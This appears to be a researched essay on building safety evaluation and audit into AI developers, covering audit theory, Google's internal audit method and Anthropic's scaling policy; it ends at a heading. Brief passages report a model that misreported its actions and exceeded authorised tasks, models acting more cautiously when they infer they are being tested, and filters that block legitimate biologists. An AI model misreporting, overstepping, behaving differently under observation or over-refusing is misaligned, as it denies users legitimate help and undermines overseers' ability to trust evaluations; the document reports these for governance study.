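# Building safety evaluation and audit into AI developers

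## What it means to make evaluation and audit part of an AI developer

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They test their models for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, and several have published a safety framework, a set of rules stating which tests and safeguards are required for each dangerous capability. Employees proposed some of this work, executives ordered some of it, and governments, courts and customers have demanded more. Making evaluation and audit part of a developer means making this testing and checking a fixed part of how the company makes decisions, so that it continues after the people who began it have left and when its results are unwelcome.

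Banks, aircraft makers and government departments faced this difficulty before AI developers did. They have long employed people to find fault with their colleagues' work, and have sometimes ignored what those people found.

### One release decision

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or whether a safeguard works. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) explains that in machine learning the word has usually meant benchmarking, in which researchers run a model on a standard set of problems and score the answers by an agreed measure. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and compare, but they miss much of what happens when real people use a system or try to break it. They also stop being useful when the test questions have leaked into the training data or when every new model scores close to full marks. Developers therefore also give a model tools and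 a long task, and watch what it does.

OpenAI did some testing of this kind on GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. On 28 September the company said it had shelved the release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found that the model did not always accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond the task a user had authorised without checking back. The model had improved in that it was less likely than before to stop without finishing a job, but Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, found it hard to balance that persistence against staying within bounds. Test results can't determine how much of one to give up for the other, so somebody at OpenAI had to decide.

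An audit uses evidence to check an organisation's claims and practices against stated criteria. An auditor of the Astra decision might run no tests. The auditor would first establish whether the staff had tested the version of the model that the company meant to ship, with the same safeguards switched on, or an earlier one. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the Wall Street Journal did not say which two. The auditor would need to identify them and find out whether they measure the behaviour that the company's own rules are about. Jain also said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", so the auditor would check whether anyone had written the bar down before the results came in. Last, the auditor would read minutes and messages and talk to the people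 involved to find out who saw the results, when they saw them, and whether better results would have changed the decision.

These checks matter more when a launch goes ahead than when it is cancelled, because a cancellation makes the news. If a company ships a model despite a bad result, or after replacing a hard test with an easy one, outsiders can't distinguish that model from one that passed.

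Definitions of "evaluation" and "audit" vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses a model, a system or the organisation running it, and verification as the confirmation of a specific claim. In its definition, a frontier AI audit involves both and is carried out by outsiders with deep access to non-public information. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) requires only that an audit be systematic, independent and based on evidence, which allows the company's own employees to be auditors. Inside AI companies, "evaluation" nearly always means a test of a model or its safeguards, and this narrower sense distinguishes evaluation from audit more clearly.

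Brundage and colleagues think that even very good model tests are not enough, because risk also comes from hardware, security and the way a company governs itself, and because a model can do harm even if its developer uses it only internally. Testing from inside a company can also give misleading results. Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, reported in August 2026 that frontier models behave somewhat differently depending on who they infer they are talking to, and that they answer more cautiously when they infer it is an AI company's employee. The effects were small on average, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), but they can make a model seem more cautious to the company's own testers than it is with other users.

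Developers change their models and the surrounding software constantly, so an audit finding that was right when the auditor wrote it can mislead within days or weeks. Documents alone are also a poor basis for an audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no further than an auditor with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. One way to provide this is through embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems.

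### The three lines

Large companies in many industries divide this work according to the three lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, sets out the standard version in a position paper, *The IIA's Three Lines Model*. The first line is the people who make and deliver the product and are responsible for the risks that come with it. The second line, which usually includes compliance, security and risk management, helps the first line manage those risks and challenges how it does so. The third line, internal audit, checks the other two and answers to the board.

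In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) worked out what this would look like at an AI company. At a research laboratory, responsibility for a risk would start with the senior researcher in charge of a project and run up to an executive such as the chief technology officer. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) places the risk management department in the second line of defense, as a check on the department that develops and operates the system.

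The team that runs safety evaluations is harder to assign to one line. It does first-line work if it builds tests for a project leader who may ignore the results, but it is closer to the second line if it can delay a launch that the project leader wants. The IIA lets companies blend the two roles, and says that second-line staff are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. By that definition, OpenAI's safety systems staff are part of management, however strict their tests are.

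A few arrangements keep internal auditors independent. The board hires and fires the chief audit executive, approves the audit plan and its budget, and meets the executive without managers present. Auditors have access to any person or record they need. They also do not audit anything they run or recently ran, because they would be judging their own work.

Nobody really knows how well the model works. It spread quickly after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, and in a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said that their organisation followed it. Yet Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk. The nearest evidence covers only internal audit and only perceptions of risk. In a survey with 37 respondents at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited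 ones.

Critics of the model say that second-line staff are too close to the people who earn the profits, often lack the expertise to challenge them, and may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show. They also say that each of the three groups may assume another is handling a problem. Schuett still thought the model could plausibly work, and expected the result to depend mostly on how a company implements it.

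In 2022 he found no public sign that the big technology companies or the AI laboratories had adopted the model, although the technology companies did have internal audit departments. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) argue for such a function partly because they found that outside checks on frontier developers were still largely confined to narrow technical questions.

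### Champions, sponsors and external pressure

A champion is an employee who pushes for a new practice without the formal authority to impose it. Champions know which test is too easy, which dataset nobody has looked at and which colleague will speak up about it, and an outsider might need months to learn as much. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a study of people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies, reports that these champions lacked leadership support, authority, money and any formal review early in development. Colleagues on the product teams were mostly agreeable and said they wanted to help, but the ethics workers had to rely on personal persuasion and carried the risk themselves. The study suggests that some employers may have meant the role to be symbolic. A champion in that position can persuade one product team and have to make the same argument again to the next.

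A sponsor is a senior leader who gives a practice money, authority and protection. With a sponsor, an evaluation team can hire, buy computing time and tell a product manager that a launch must wait. But the sponsor is rarely close enough to the work to judge whether a test is good, and is usually also responsible for revenue and launch dates. Sponsors also leave or change their minds, and a practice that depends on one executive loses its protection when that happens.

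External pressure covers demands from law, regulators, courts, customers, the press and the public. In its strongest forms, it can compel a whole company to act, which neither champions nor sponsors can do. Ho and colleagues describe a law school that was about to license a generative AI product when it found a clause in the contract forbidding any "test or review" of the system. The supplier dropped the usage restrictions after last-minute negotiations. A US federal agency would have had a stronger starting position because, according to Ho and colleagues, government rules require agencies to monitor and evaluate the AI they use and to ensure that their contracts don't prevent this.

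But outsiders can only demand what they know to ask for, and often they can only check what the company shows them. In 2023, seven leading AI companies made public, voluntary commitments to the White House that nobody could enforce, including one to red-team their models, which means attacking them to find flaws. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) cites later research by Wang and colleagues that found widespread partial compliance, with marketing used in place of reporting.

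### Adopting a rule without changing the work

Decoupling is sociologists' term for the gap between a rule that an organisation adopts and the work that its members go on doing. The idea comes from *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), which starts from field researchers' repeated finding that people broke the rules and left decisions unimplemented. This was puzzling because the standard theories held that organisations create departments, procedures and job titles to help coordinate work.

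They argued that organisations adopt many structures because outsiders expect them to. A firm without a safety department looks negligent, whether or not the department would make it safer, and a firm with one gains legitimacy and resources. But the general rules that come with these structures conflict with the needs of particular jobs, and following them exactly takes time and money. An organisation could refuse the rules, but it would lose legitimacy. It could admit that the rules do not fit, or promise to reform, but either would concede that its present structure is poor. So it keeps the structure and lets the work depart from the rules.

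Meyer and Rowan's view of inspection is awkward for anyone who wants to build evaluation into a company. They argue that close checking in an organisation of this kind "merely makes public a record of inefficiency and inconsistency". Managers therefore have a reason to keep the checking light, and the organisation's goals drift towards things that nobody can fail at. Hospitals, for example, aim to treat patients rather than cure them. This can happen without bad faith. Meyer and Rowan thought that most participants sincerely assume their colleagues are doing their jobs properly, and that this confidence lets the arrangement last.

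They also expected decoupling to be most common where the technology is ambiguous and the output is hard to appraise. Customers and governments can inspect a car, and it can be condemned under the law, but a high-school graduate is much harder to condemn. They named research and development units among their examples, and safety work at a frontier developer seems to fit the description uncomfortably well. Their article presents a theory with illustrations, though, and doesn't measure how common decoupling is.

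Decoupling can affect the audit itself. Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) describes the explosion of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, when medical, environmental, teaching and many other audits were added to financial ones. Power called auditing a ritual of verification. *Can AI be Auditable?* quotes his description of an audit as "an active process of making things auditable", rather than an inspection of something ready-made. The parties have to agree on what counts as evidence, and the organisation has to produce it. A company may then become very good at producing the evidence without improving what the evidence was meant to show.

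*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of the software that forensic laboratories use to interpret DNA, uses the term "audit washing" for an audit that lends credibility to an inadequate system. It cites research on New York City's Local Law 144, which requires audits of AI hiring tools. An audit can apparently satisfy that law without fully assessing bias. A loosely written standard is enough to cause this, even if the auditors don't cheat.

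*Auditing of AI* (2024) borrows Power's phrase about ritual but draws a more favorable conclusion. It argues that a regular and visible procedure can build trust between parties whose interests conflict, even when it cannot remove every risk. Power's own later work, *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), argues that auditing does not inherently subvert the values of the work it examines and may add to them. So to tell whether a check is empty, one has to look at what the checkers could do, because the presence of ritual does not settle the question.

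### Five questions

The same five questions serve for an AI developer, a bank or a ministry.

1. Who started the practice? A champion, a sponsor and a regulator each leave a different gap for somebody else to fill.
2. What could the people doing it see? Testers may have had the finished model or an early version, and auditors may have had the company's internal records or only a summary of them.
3. Could it change a decision? The best evidence is a case in which a result delayed or stopped something that powerful people wanted.
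4. What did the organisation publish, and who chose what to leave out?
5. Did the practice outlast the people who began it?

Press accounts of the Astra decision answer the third question fairly well, if one accepts OpenAI's word that the test results were the reason for it. They answer the fourth less well, because the public has the company's description of the results but not the names of the two evaluations.

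## Google's internal audit method and the staff who championed it

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a method for a company's own employees to audit an AI system before launch. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google. The ninth, Deborah Raji, was a fellow at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include Google. Two of the Google authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, jointly led the company's ethical AI team when the paper appeared, but neither worked at Google a little over a year later.

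Raji and colleagues wanted audits inside the company because outside auditors usually arrive after a product has harmed somebody, and see only its outputs. Employees can look at the training data and at unfinished versions of a model, and can raise a problem while the engineers still have time to change the design. The method borrows from aerospace, medical devices and finance, which have long kept records that an auditor can follow. Raji and colleagues called the process "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and thought AI development needed to slow down.

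### Auditing a photo booth

The method, SMACTR, is named after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Most of the artifacts are documents. The auditors judge a system against the company's own published AI principles, because the industry had no agreed outside standard. The paper illustrates the method with an imaginary consultancy, Company X, and two imaginary clients. One runs photo booths and wants a camera that takes the picture when the customer smiles. The other wants a tool to screen for child abuse.

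| Stage | Main documents |
|---|---|
| Scoping | Statement of the principles that apply; product requirements; ethical review of the intended use; social impact assessment |
| Mapping | List of the people involved; map of the system and how the company develops it; review of older design records; notes from interviews with engineers |
| Artifact collection | Checklist of required documents; model cards; datasheets describing the data |
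| Testing | Results of attempts to make the system fail; chart rating each ethical risk |
| Reflection | Final risk analysis; plan for fixing problems; design history file; summary report |

During scoping, the auditors hardly touch the system. They read the client's request, look at how similar products have turned out, and ask who might suffer if this one went wrong. A review board that includes independent experts and people from marginalised groups records its views, since engineers may not notice their own assumptions. The photo booth looks fairly harmless at this point, with annoyed or excluded customers as the worst outcome, but a bad screening tool could lead to a child's death or break up a family.

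During mapping, the auditors also find out who made which decision and interview them, because a dataset that makes sense to one team can still cause trouble when combined with another team's choice. They then begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a technique from safety engineering that lists the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each. For the smile detector, the list includes the possibility that the booth may not work for autistic customers or for customers whose culture has different habits about smiling in photographs.

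Next, the auditors collect the documents that the engineers should already have written. If some are missing or scattered among teams, the auditors can sometimes make the engineers write them late, or can write the documents themselves. The smile detector was trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The CelebA datasheet shows that almost 78% of the faces are 45 or younger. The detector's model card, a short account of the model and its limits, lists treating a smile as evidence of happiness as a possible misuse.

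The auditors then try to make the system fail, starting with the failures they ranked most serious. They find that the detector works less well for some underrepresented groups, which conflicts with Company X's fairness principle. The detector also handles images of faces, which raises a privacy risk. They rate each risk high, medium or low by how likely it is and how much harm it would do.

In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the principles and agree on a plan with the engineers. Company X might retrain the detector on more varied faces, turn the automatic shutter off by default, and reassure customers about how it stores their pictures. It could then reasonably approve the product. The screening tool is a harder case, and the company might delay or cancel it.

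The method leaves some of the hardest decisions to other people. It begins after a company has decided to audit a system, and doesn't cover how to choose which systems need an audit. Raji and colleagues expected engineers to ask how close the error rates for different groups must be before a system is acceptable. They thought the field could develop such thresholds, as safety engineering has, but they did not propose any. At the end of the five stages, the auditors present their findings to the company's leadership and the product team, and the company could still launch the system despite a bad result.

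Raji and colleagues knew that internal auditors share their employer's interests, and warned that an audit could become reputation management. They noted that in aviation and pharmaceuticals, internal audit is one part of a larger system of required checks. Both clients in their paper were invented, so it shows how an audit might run but provides no evidence that one changed a product at Google.

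### Gebru and Mitchell leave Google

In late 2020 Google asked Gebru to withdraw a paper on the ethics of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which she had written with colleagues at Google and elsewhere. NDTV reports that, by her account, she refused to retract the paper or take the Google authors' names off it. She gave her managers conditions for staying at the company. She also emailed an internal list for women and their allies, advising colleagues to stop filling in diversity paperwork because it didn't matter. VentureBeat quotes her email: "There is no way more documents or more conversations will achieve anything."

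Google says Gebru resigned. Jeff Dean, head of Google's research division, told staff that she had issued an ultimatum, according to Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Gebru says Google fired her. MIT Technology Review (2020) reports that she had asked to negotiate a leaving date after her holiday, and that she lost access to her work email before she got back. Her managers told her that parts of her message to the list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager", as Columbia Journalism Review reports, and made her departure immediate. The two accounts agree on most of the events but differ on whether saying you will leave unless certain conditions are met amounts to resigning.

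Dean also defended the decision on the paper, saying that reviewers thought it ignored research that had partly addressed the problems it described (Fortune, 2020). He also complained that the authors had submitted it for review a day before the deadline, when the company requires two weeks (AI News, 2021). Gebru's team disputed the complaint about timing, and an internal analysis seen by The Verge (2020) found that 41% of approvals came after the deadline. If that is right, lateness alone can't explain why Google stopped this paper, since it approved many other late papers. The figure has no bearing on the reviewers' criticism of the content, but uneven enforcement makes it hard to know whether the rule or the paper's message decided the matter.

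More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest, and AI News reports that David Baker, an engineering director, resigned after 16 years. Mitchell openly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru. In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell as well, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential documents and colleagues' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing.

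That month Google put Marian Croak, a vice-president of engineering, in charge of a new central organisation for responsible AI. NDTV reports that Dean also set out a plan to clarify how Google approves research papers, as the company ended its investigation into Gebru's departure. Croak was senior enough to act as a sponsor, which Gebru and Mitchell had not been. It is unclear how much of the audit method her organisation used. At least one of the method's lead authors, Andrew Smart, was still at Google Research in 2023, when he co-wrote *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, the study of ethics workers at technology companies.

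The departures suggest that Gebru and Mitchell lacked a protection that auditors need, although neither departure followed a product audit, so they do not show that Google suppressed an audit finding. An auditor has to report unwelcome things about the employer's technology, which is roughly what Gebru's paper did. Unlike a chief audit executive in the three lines model, Gebru and Mitchell were research managers whom Google's executives could remove without asking the board.

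### What champions told researchers

Four interview studies describe people doing this kind of work at technology companies, most of them unnamed. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, interviewed 17 people at firms with more than 1,000 employees, nearly all of whom had some responsibility for ethics. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, wrote a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 companies, first through interviews and then in workshops. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, mostly in the United States. *Walking the Walk* draws on interviews with 25 of the more than 150 people contacted, including four who worked in machine learning but had no ethics role.

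These samples aren't representative. The researchers found many interviewees through other interviewees, and many of the people approached for *Walking the Walk* declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. Those who did talk may have had more to complain about than most, or less to lose. Interviews also can't measure how much difference a champion makes, though health care researchers have tried to measure this with experiments. Much of the work concerned fairness in relatively ordinary products, and Anthropic did not yet exist when Metcalf, Madaio, Rakova and their colleagues did their interviews. Still, the four studies agree on a good deal.

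Product launches determine the schedule for fairness evaluations. Leaders set the launch dates, and product managers control the staff, time and money the evaluations need. In *Walking the Walk*, ethics workers said that teams often consulted them after training a model and shortly before releasing it, when any serious objection meant a delay. One attributed this to pressure to get the product out. Early consultations went much better. A participant in the checklist study reported being paid to go fast and said that competitors released something every week.

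Some managers saw no need for the work. A director at a large company told the *Walking the Walk* interviewer that he had never had to consult the fairness team, because the company was well managed and such issues rarely came up. Academics had publicly criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at big technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. The sample is tiny, but the result is consistent with the other evidence.

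The companies' performance measures made the champions' work harder. One doctoral student, an intern at a company that made its money from user engagement, had to show that the company would lose more by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restraining it. He never saw evidence that strong during his internship. Other champions gave engineers tools for measuring fairness, and the engineers asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%. Often there was no good answer. Raji and colleagues had acknowledged this lack of a threshold, without which an engineer can't tell whether a disappointing score counts as a failure.

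Rakova and colleagues also found that champions depended on personal relationships. Of the 26 people they interviewed, 14 worked on their initiative alone and 11 did it in their own time. One shared screenshots of an algorithm's bad results to win support. A trust and safety worker in *Walking the Walk* asked around to find out who had influence on a team before presenting anything to it. Another champion avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help make a better product. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) found practitioners going beyond their job descriptions to explain fairness to colleagues in other roles.

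This can work well with a friendly team. But champions tended to spend their effort on teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on those that didn't, so the products that most needed checking may have been checked the least.

Reorganisations break up the working relationships that champions have built. The intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what his predecessors had already tried. *Walking the Walk* is the main source for this point, although several of its interviewees raised it. A favour that one engineer owes another probably won't survive a change of manager the way a written procedure can.

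Champions also worried that raising a problem would hurt their careers. One participant in the checklist study felt like "the annoying squeaky wheel" because the process never required anyone to speak up. Another had heard senior staff tell a room of junior designers to do the ethical thing and not worry about their careers, advice that is easier to give from a senior position. Several people Rakova and colleagues interviewed in late 2019 had left their organisations by October 2020. The trust and safety worker had started the AI ethics work at his previous company. He left because he expected to find a problem just before a launch and saw that nothing would protect him if he reported it. Many of his fellow interviewees mentioned Gebru as an example of what could happen to people who raised problems.

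Champions had some help from outside. Rakova and colleagues found that most organisations acted only when the press or the law pushed them. Some interviewees used this pressure by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, the investigative news organisation, found out about a product. An interviewee told Metcalf and colleagues that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot. That argument is useful for problems that might reach a newspaper, but it does little for harm that nobody outside the company is likely to notice.

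### Documents and vetoes

Their best-known success is the model card. Mitchell, Gebru, Raji and six others proposed it in 2019 as a short document, released with a model, that explains what the model is for, how its developers built and tested it, and how well it works for different groups of people. A year earlier, Gebru and others had proposed a similar document for datasets, called a datasheet. The idea of model cards spread well beyond Google. The widely used model-sharing site Hugging Face encourages developers to attach them, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish longer documents of the same kind, called system cards, with their major models.

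Rakova and colleagues also describe several cases in which volunteer champions checked models for bias before release, and their results led the company to set up a full-time team. A small minority of the participants in *Walking the Walk* worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of each project. If the assessment found a sensitive use, a committee had to approve the product. Most of the participants who described this process liked it.

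The power to stop a product seems to have been much rarer. Metcalf and colleagues point out that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch. Some champions may therefore have stopped bad products without outsiders hearing of it, and the public record probably understates what they achieved. But when Rakova and colleagues asked 13 groups at a machine learning conference how they would improve a typical AI company, several groups wanted a veto that other considerations could not override, which suggests that such vetoes were uncommon.

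Documents are easier to introduce than an auditor's veto. One engineer can write a model card without permission from the rest of the company, and other teams can copy the format. The card also helps colleagues who want to build on the model, which can justify the effort of writing it, and outsiders can see that the company publishes one. A veto has to be granted by someone with the power to do so, and it takes a decision away from the product manager. Using it may cost the company revenue that its leaders have promised investors by a certain date. Templates also suit the culture of technology companies, which, according to Metcalf and colleagues, tend to treat ethics as a technical problem that capable engineers can solve with the right tool.

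Documents aren't always easy to produce, however. Participants in the checklist study found it hard to describe data that arrived in a continuous stream or came from another company. They also worried that teams would fill in a checklist without thinking. Pilots have skipped pre-flight checklist items that seemed redundant, and missed actions that mattered. One participant remembered people ticking off software security checklists and wrongly believing that this made them safe. Madaio and colleagues therefore left numerical targets out of their checklist and used prompts for discussion, such as an instruction to look for harm to particular groups before building anything. That makes the checklist harder to game, but it also means no answer on it can fail a product.

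Metcalf and colleagues had a more serious worry, that a well-kept file of model cards and risk charts could reassure a product team even when there were signs of trouble. They cite Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. In the years before the accident, NASA's engineers and managers had followed their risk procedures responsibly, and the procedures had helped them carry on despite repeated warning signs.

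A document can still give somebody a reason to stop a product later. Several participants in the checklist study wanted something like the "big red button" in software security, which would let an employee halt a release without becoming known as a troublemaker. They thought a formal checklist might give them some of that protection, but only if senior managers backed it. One participant described a chief technology officer telling the staff that they needed to think about ethics, "and that was magic", because the instruction now came from somebody in authority.

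## Anthropic's scaling policy, sponsored by its leadership

Anthropic's founders gave evaluation this kind of authority early. In September 2023 the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first safety framework from a frontier developer. The policy listed the dangerous abilities that Anthropic would test its models for, and committed the company to hold back any model whose safeguards were inadequate for its abilities.

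The idea came out of work with ARC Evals, a small team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center. The team had tested GPT-4 and an early version of Anthropic's Claude for the ability to act on their own. Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023. METR's *Updates* shows that ARC Evals announced its plan to become a separate organisation that same day, and a week later published its own description of what a responsible scaling policy should contain. In December it renamed itself METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research.

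The board approved the first version, and Dario Amodei, a co-founder and the chief executive, presented it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, ran the policy at first, and a third, Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, took over a year later. Gebru and Mitchell had no comparable sponsor for their audit work at Google.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains why a company would do this. He calls the strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a leading developer shows that a responsible practice is possible, and competition for staff and customers then pushes its rivals to copy it. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a practice, Amodei asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. This is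 Amodei's account of his own strategy, but it gives a chief executive a commercial reason to fund safety work, at least where recruits and customers can see it.

### The rules until February 2026

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Most models fell under ASL-2. A model needed the stricter ASL-3 safeguards once it reached a capability threshold, an ability that made the existing safeguards inadequate. One threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In March 2025, according to the policy's page on Anthropic's website, the company added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. It also split its AI research threshold in two. A model would reach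 the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress.

At first, staff ran evaluations every three months. From October 2024, they fully tested a model when it was markedly more capable than the last one they had tested, or when six months of improvements had built up. If they could not show that the model's capabilities were below a threshold, the company had to put the required safeguards in place.

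Anthropic's plans for ASL-3 included safeguards against misuse and theft. To prevent misuse, smaller models called classifiers would check a user's request and Claude's answer as Claude wrote it, and cut the answer off if it looked dangerous. To protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, Anthropic would require employees to have a colleague's approval and a hardware key to access them, and its security team would plant fake weights to catch intruders.

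Staff wrote up the test results in a capability report and, where necessary, the safeguards in a second report. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer then decided whether the model could go ahead, and informed the board. The officer also interpreted the policy and checked major contracts against it. Changes to the policy needed the board's approval. The officer had much more authority than an ethics champion usually has, but lacked the independence of an internal auditor. Kaplan was also chief science officer, and helped to lead the research that produced the models he was judging.

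Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Under the 2024 rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer told the Trust about their decisions, and the board consulted it before changing the policy. The Trust could not veto the decisions or the policy changes.

Employees could report a suspected breach anonymously to the responsible scaling officer, or to the board if the complaint was about the officer. In February 2026 Anthropic added reporting channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a violation. Asking is easier than making an accusation, so the informal option could matter a good deal to people like those in the checklist study, who feared being seen as a squeaky wheel.

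Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024 and disclosed four shortfalls:

- It had finished its latest round of evaluations three days late.
- It had replaced the placeholder tests of autonomy named in the policy without changing the policy, which one reading of the text required.
- Some tests left out basic ways of getting the best from a model, such as asking it to reason step by step or letting it try several times. A model tested like this can look weaker than it is.
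- The tests in one area were not designed to show the safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic judged that none of these breaches had put anyone at much risk. In three of the four cases, its remedy included changing the policy, for example by doubling the interval between evaluations. The longer interval has some merit, since rushed tests are often bad. But the company itself found the breaches, judged how serious they were, and rewrote some of the rules it had broken.

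The policy changed at least one launch. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, the first time it had used them, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold. But earlier that month it had made the ASL-3 security standard slightly easier to meet by amending a footnote so that the standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. In a reply to a critic, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei says that the company's biological filters block legitimate biologists and that competitors advertise their own models as more permissive.

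### Other companies adopt frameworks

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under it, OpenAI rated the risk of its models from low to critical in areas such as cybersecurity, and committed not to release a model that still rated above medium with safeguards in place. In a 2025 revision, the company said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

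Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. Its "critical capability levels" work much like Anthropic's thresholds, with early-warning tests meant to show when a model is approaching one. The company planned to implement the framework fully by early 2025.

Also in May 2024, 16 companies signed voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to publish frameworks of this kind before the next summit, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. In February 2025, the month of that summit, METR listed eight companies with published policies.

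GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic's, and finds that the frameworks also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. This gives Amodei's theory some support, at least for documents. But a competitor can copy the format of a framework, like that of a model card, without copying the work behind it, and the number of frameworks doesn't show how many launches they have delayed.

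### Version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced it with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite with an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

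Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap and to issue a risk report every three to six months. The roadmap sets out the company's plans for "Security, Alignment, Safeguards, and Policy", according to its announcement, quoted by AI for Less Suffering. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

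MarketNews reposted the announcement and summarized the company's reasons: the thresholds had turned out to be vaguer than Anthropic expected, regulation was moving slowly, and one company could hardly meet the demands of the highest safety levels alone. The first reason is easy to believe. Two weeks before it rewrote the policy, Anthropic had decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the lower research threshold, and admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". A less charitable reading of the same facts is that the company changed its rules as its models approached a point where the old rules would have been burdensome.

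Mowshowitz took roughly that view. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he argues that the change broke promises many people had relied on in making important decisions. He treats the new policy as a flexible plan that may influence what Anthropic does but does not bind it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode also included the loss of the unilateral commitments in a list of complaints about the company. Amodei replied that Anthropic needed the flexibility. He pointed to costly choices the company had made anyway, such as keeping its Mythos models from general release between February and June 2026 while it built stronger defences against their use in cyberattacks.

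GovAI sided with Anthropic, with reservations. It thought that being honest about constraints was better than keeping a commitment the company wouldn't follow in practice, though the net effect would depend on how Anthropic carried out the new policy and how its competitors reacted. The point about honesty is fair, but it doesn't answer the critics' main objection. People outside the company had treated the pledge as a limit on its leaders, even though the board could remove it on a proposal from the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer. The leadership withdrew the pledge when it was most likely to matter.

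Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but did not commit it to pausing. Version 3.2, later that month, allowed the Trust to request an outside review of a risk report, gave it approval over the choice of reviewers, and required the company to brief it regularly. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. In mid-November, Zinner found no entry on the policy's page later than the August risk report.

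The roadmap has at least some goals that the company could fail to reach. By January 2027 Anthropic meant to have its own method of getting past the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons, and the method had to work at least as well as the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders it pays to find such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed this goal in October, after comparing an automated system with the results of its bounty programmes between April and September. Anthropic itself set the target, ran the comparison and announced the result. An earlier goal was merely to launch some ambitious research projects. That goal was closer to what Meyer and Rowan described, though Anthropic replaced it with more detailed goals once the projects had begun.

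### Risk reports and their reviewers

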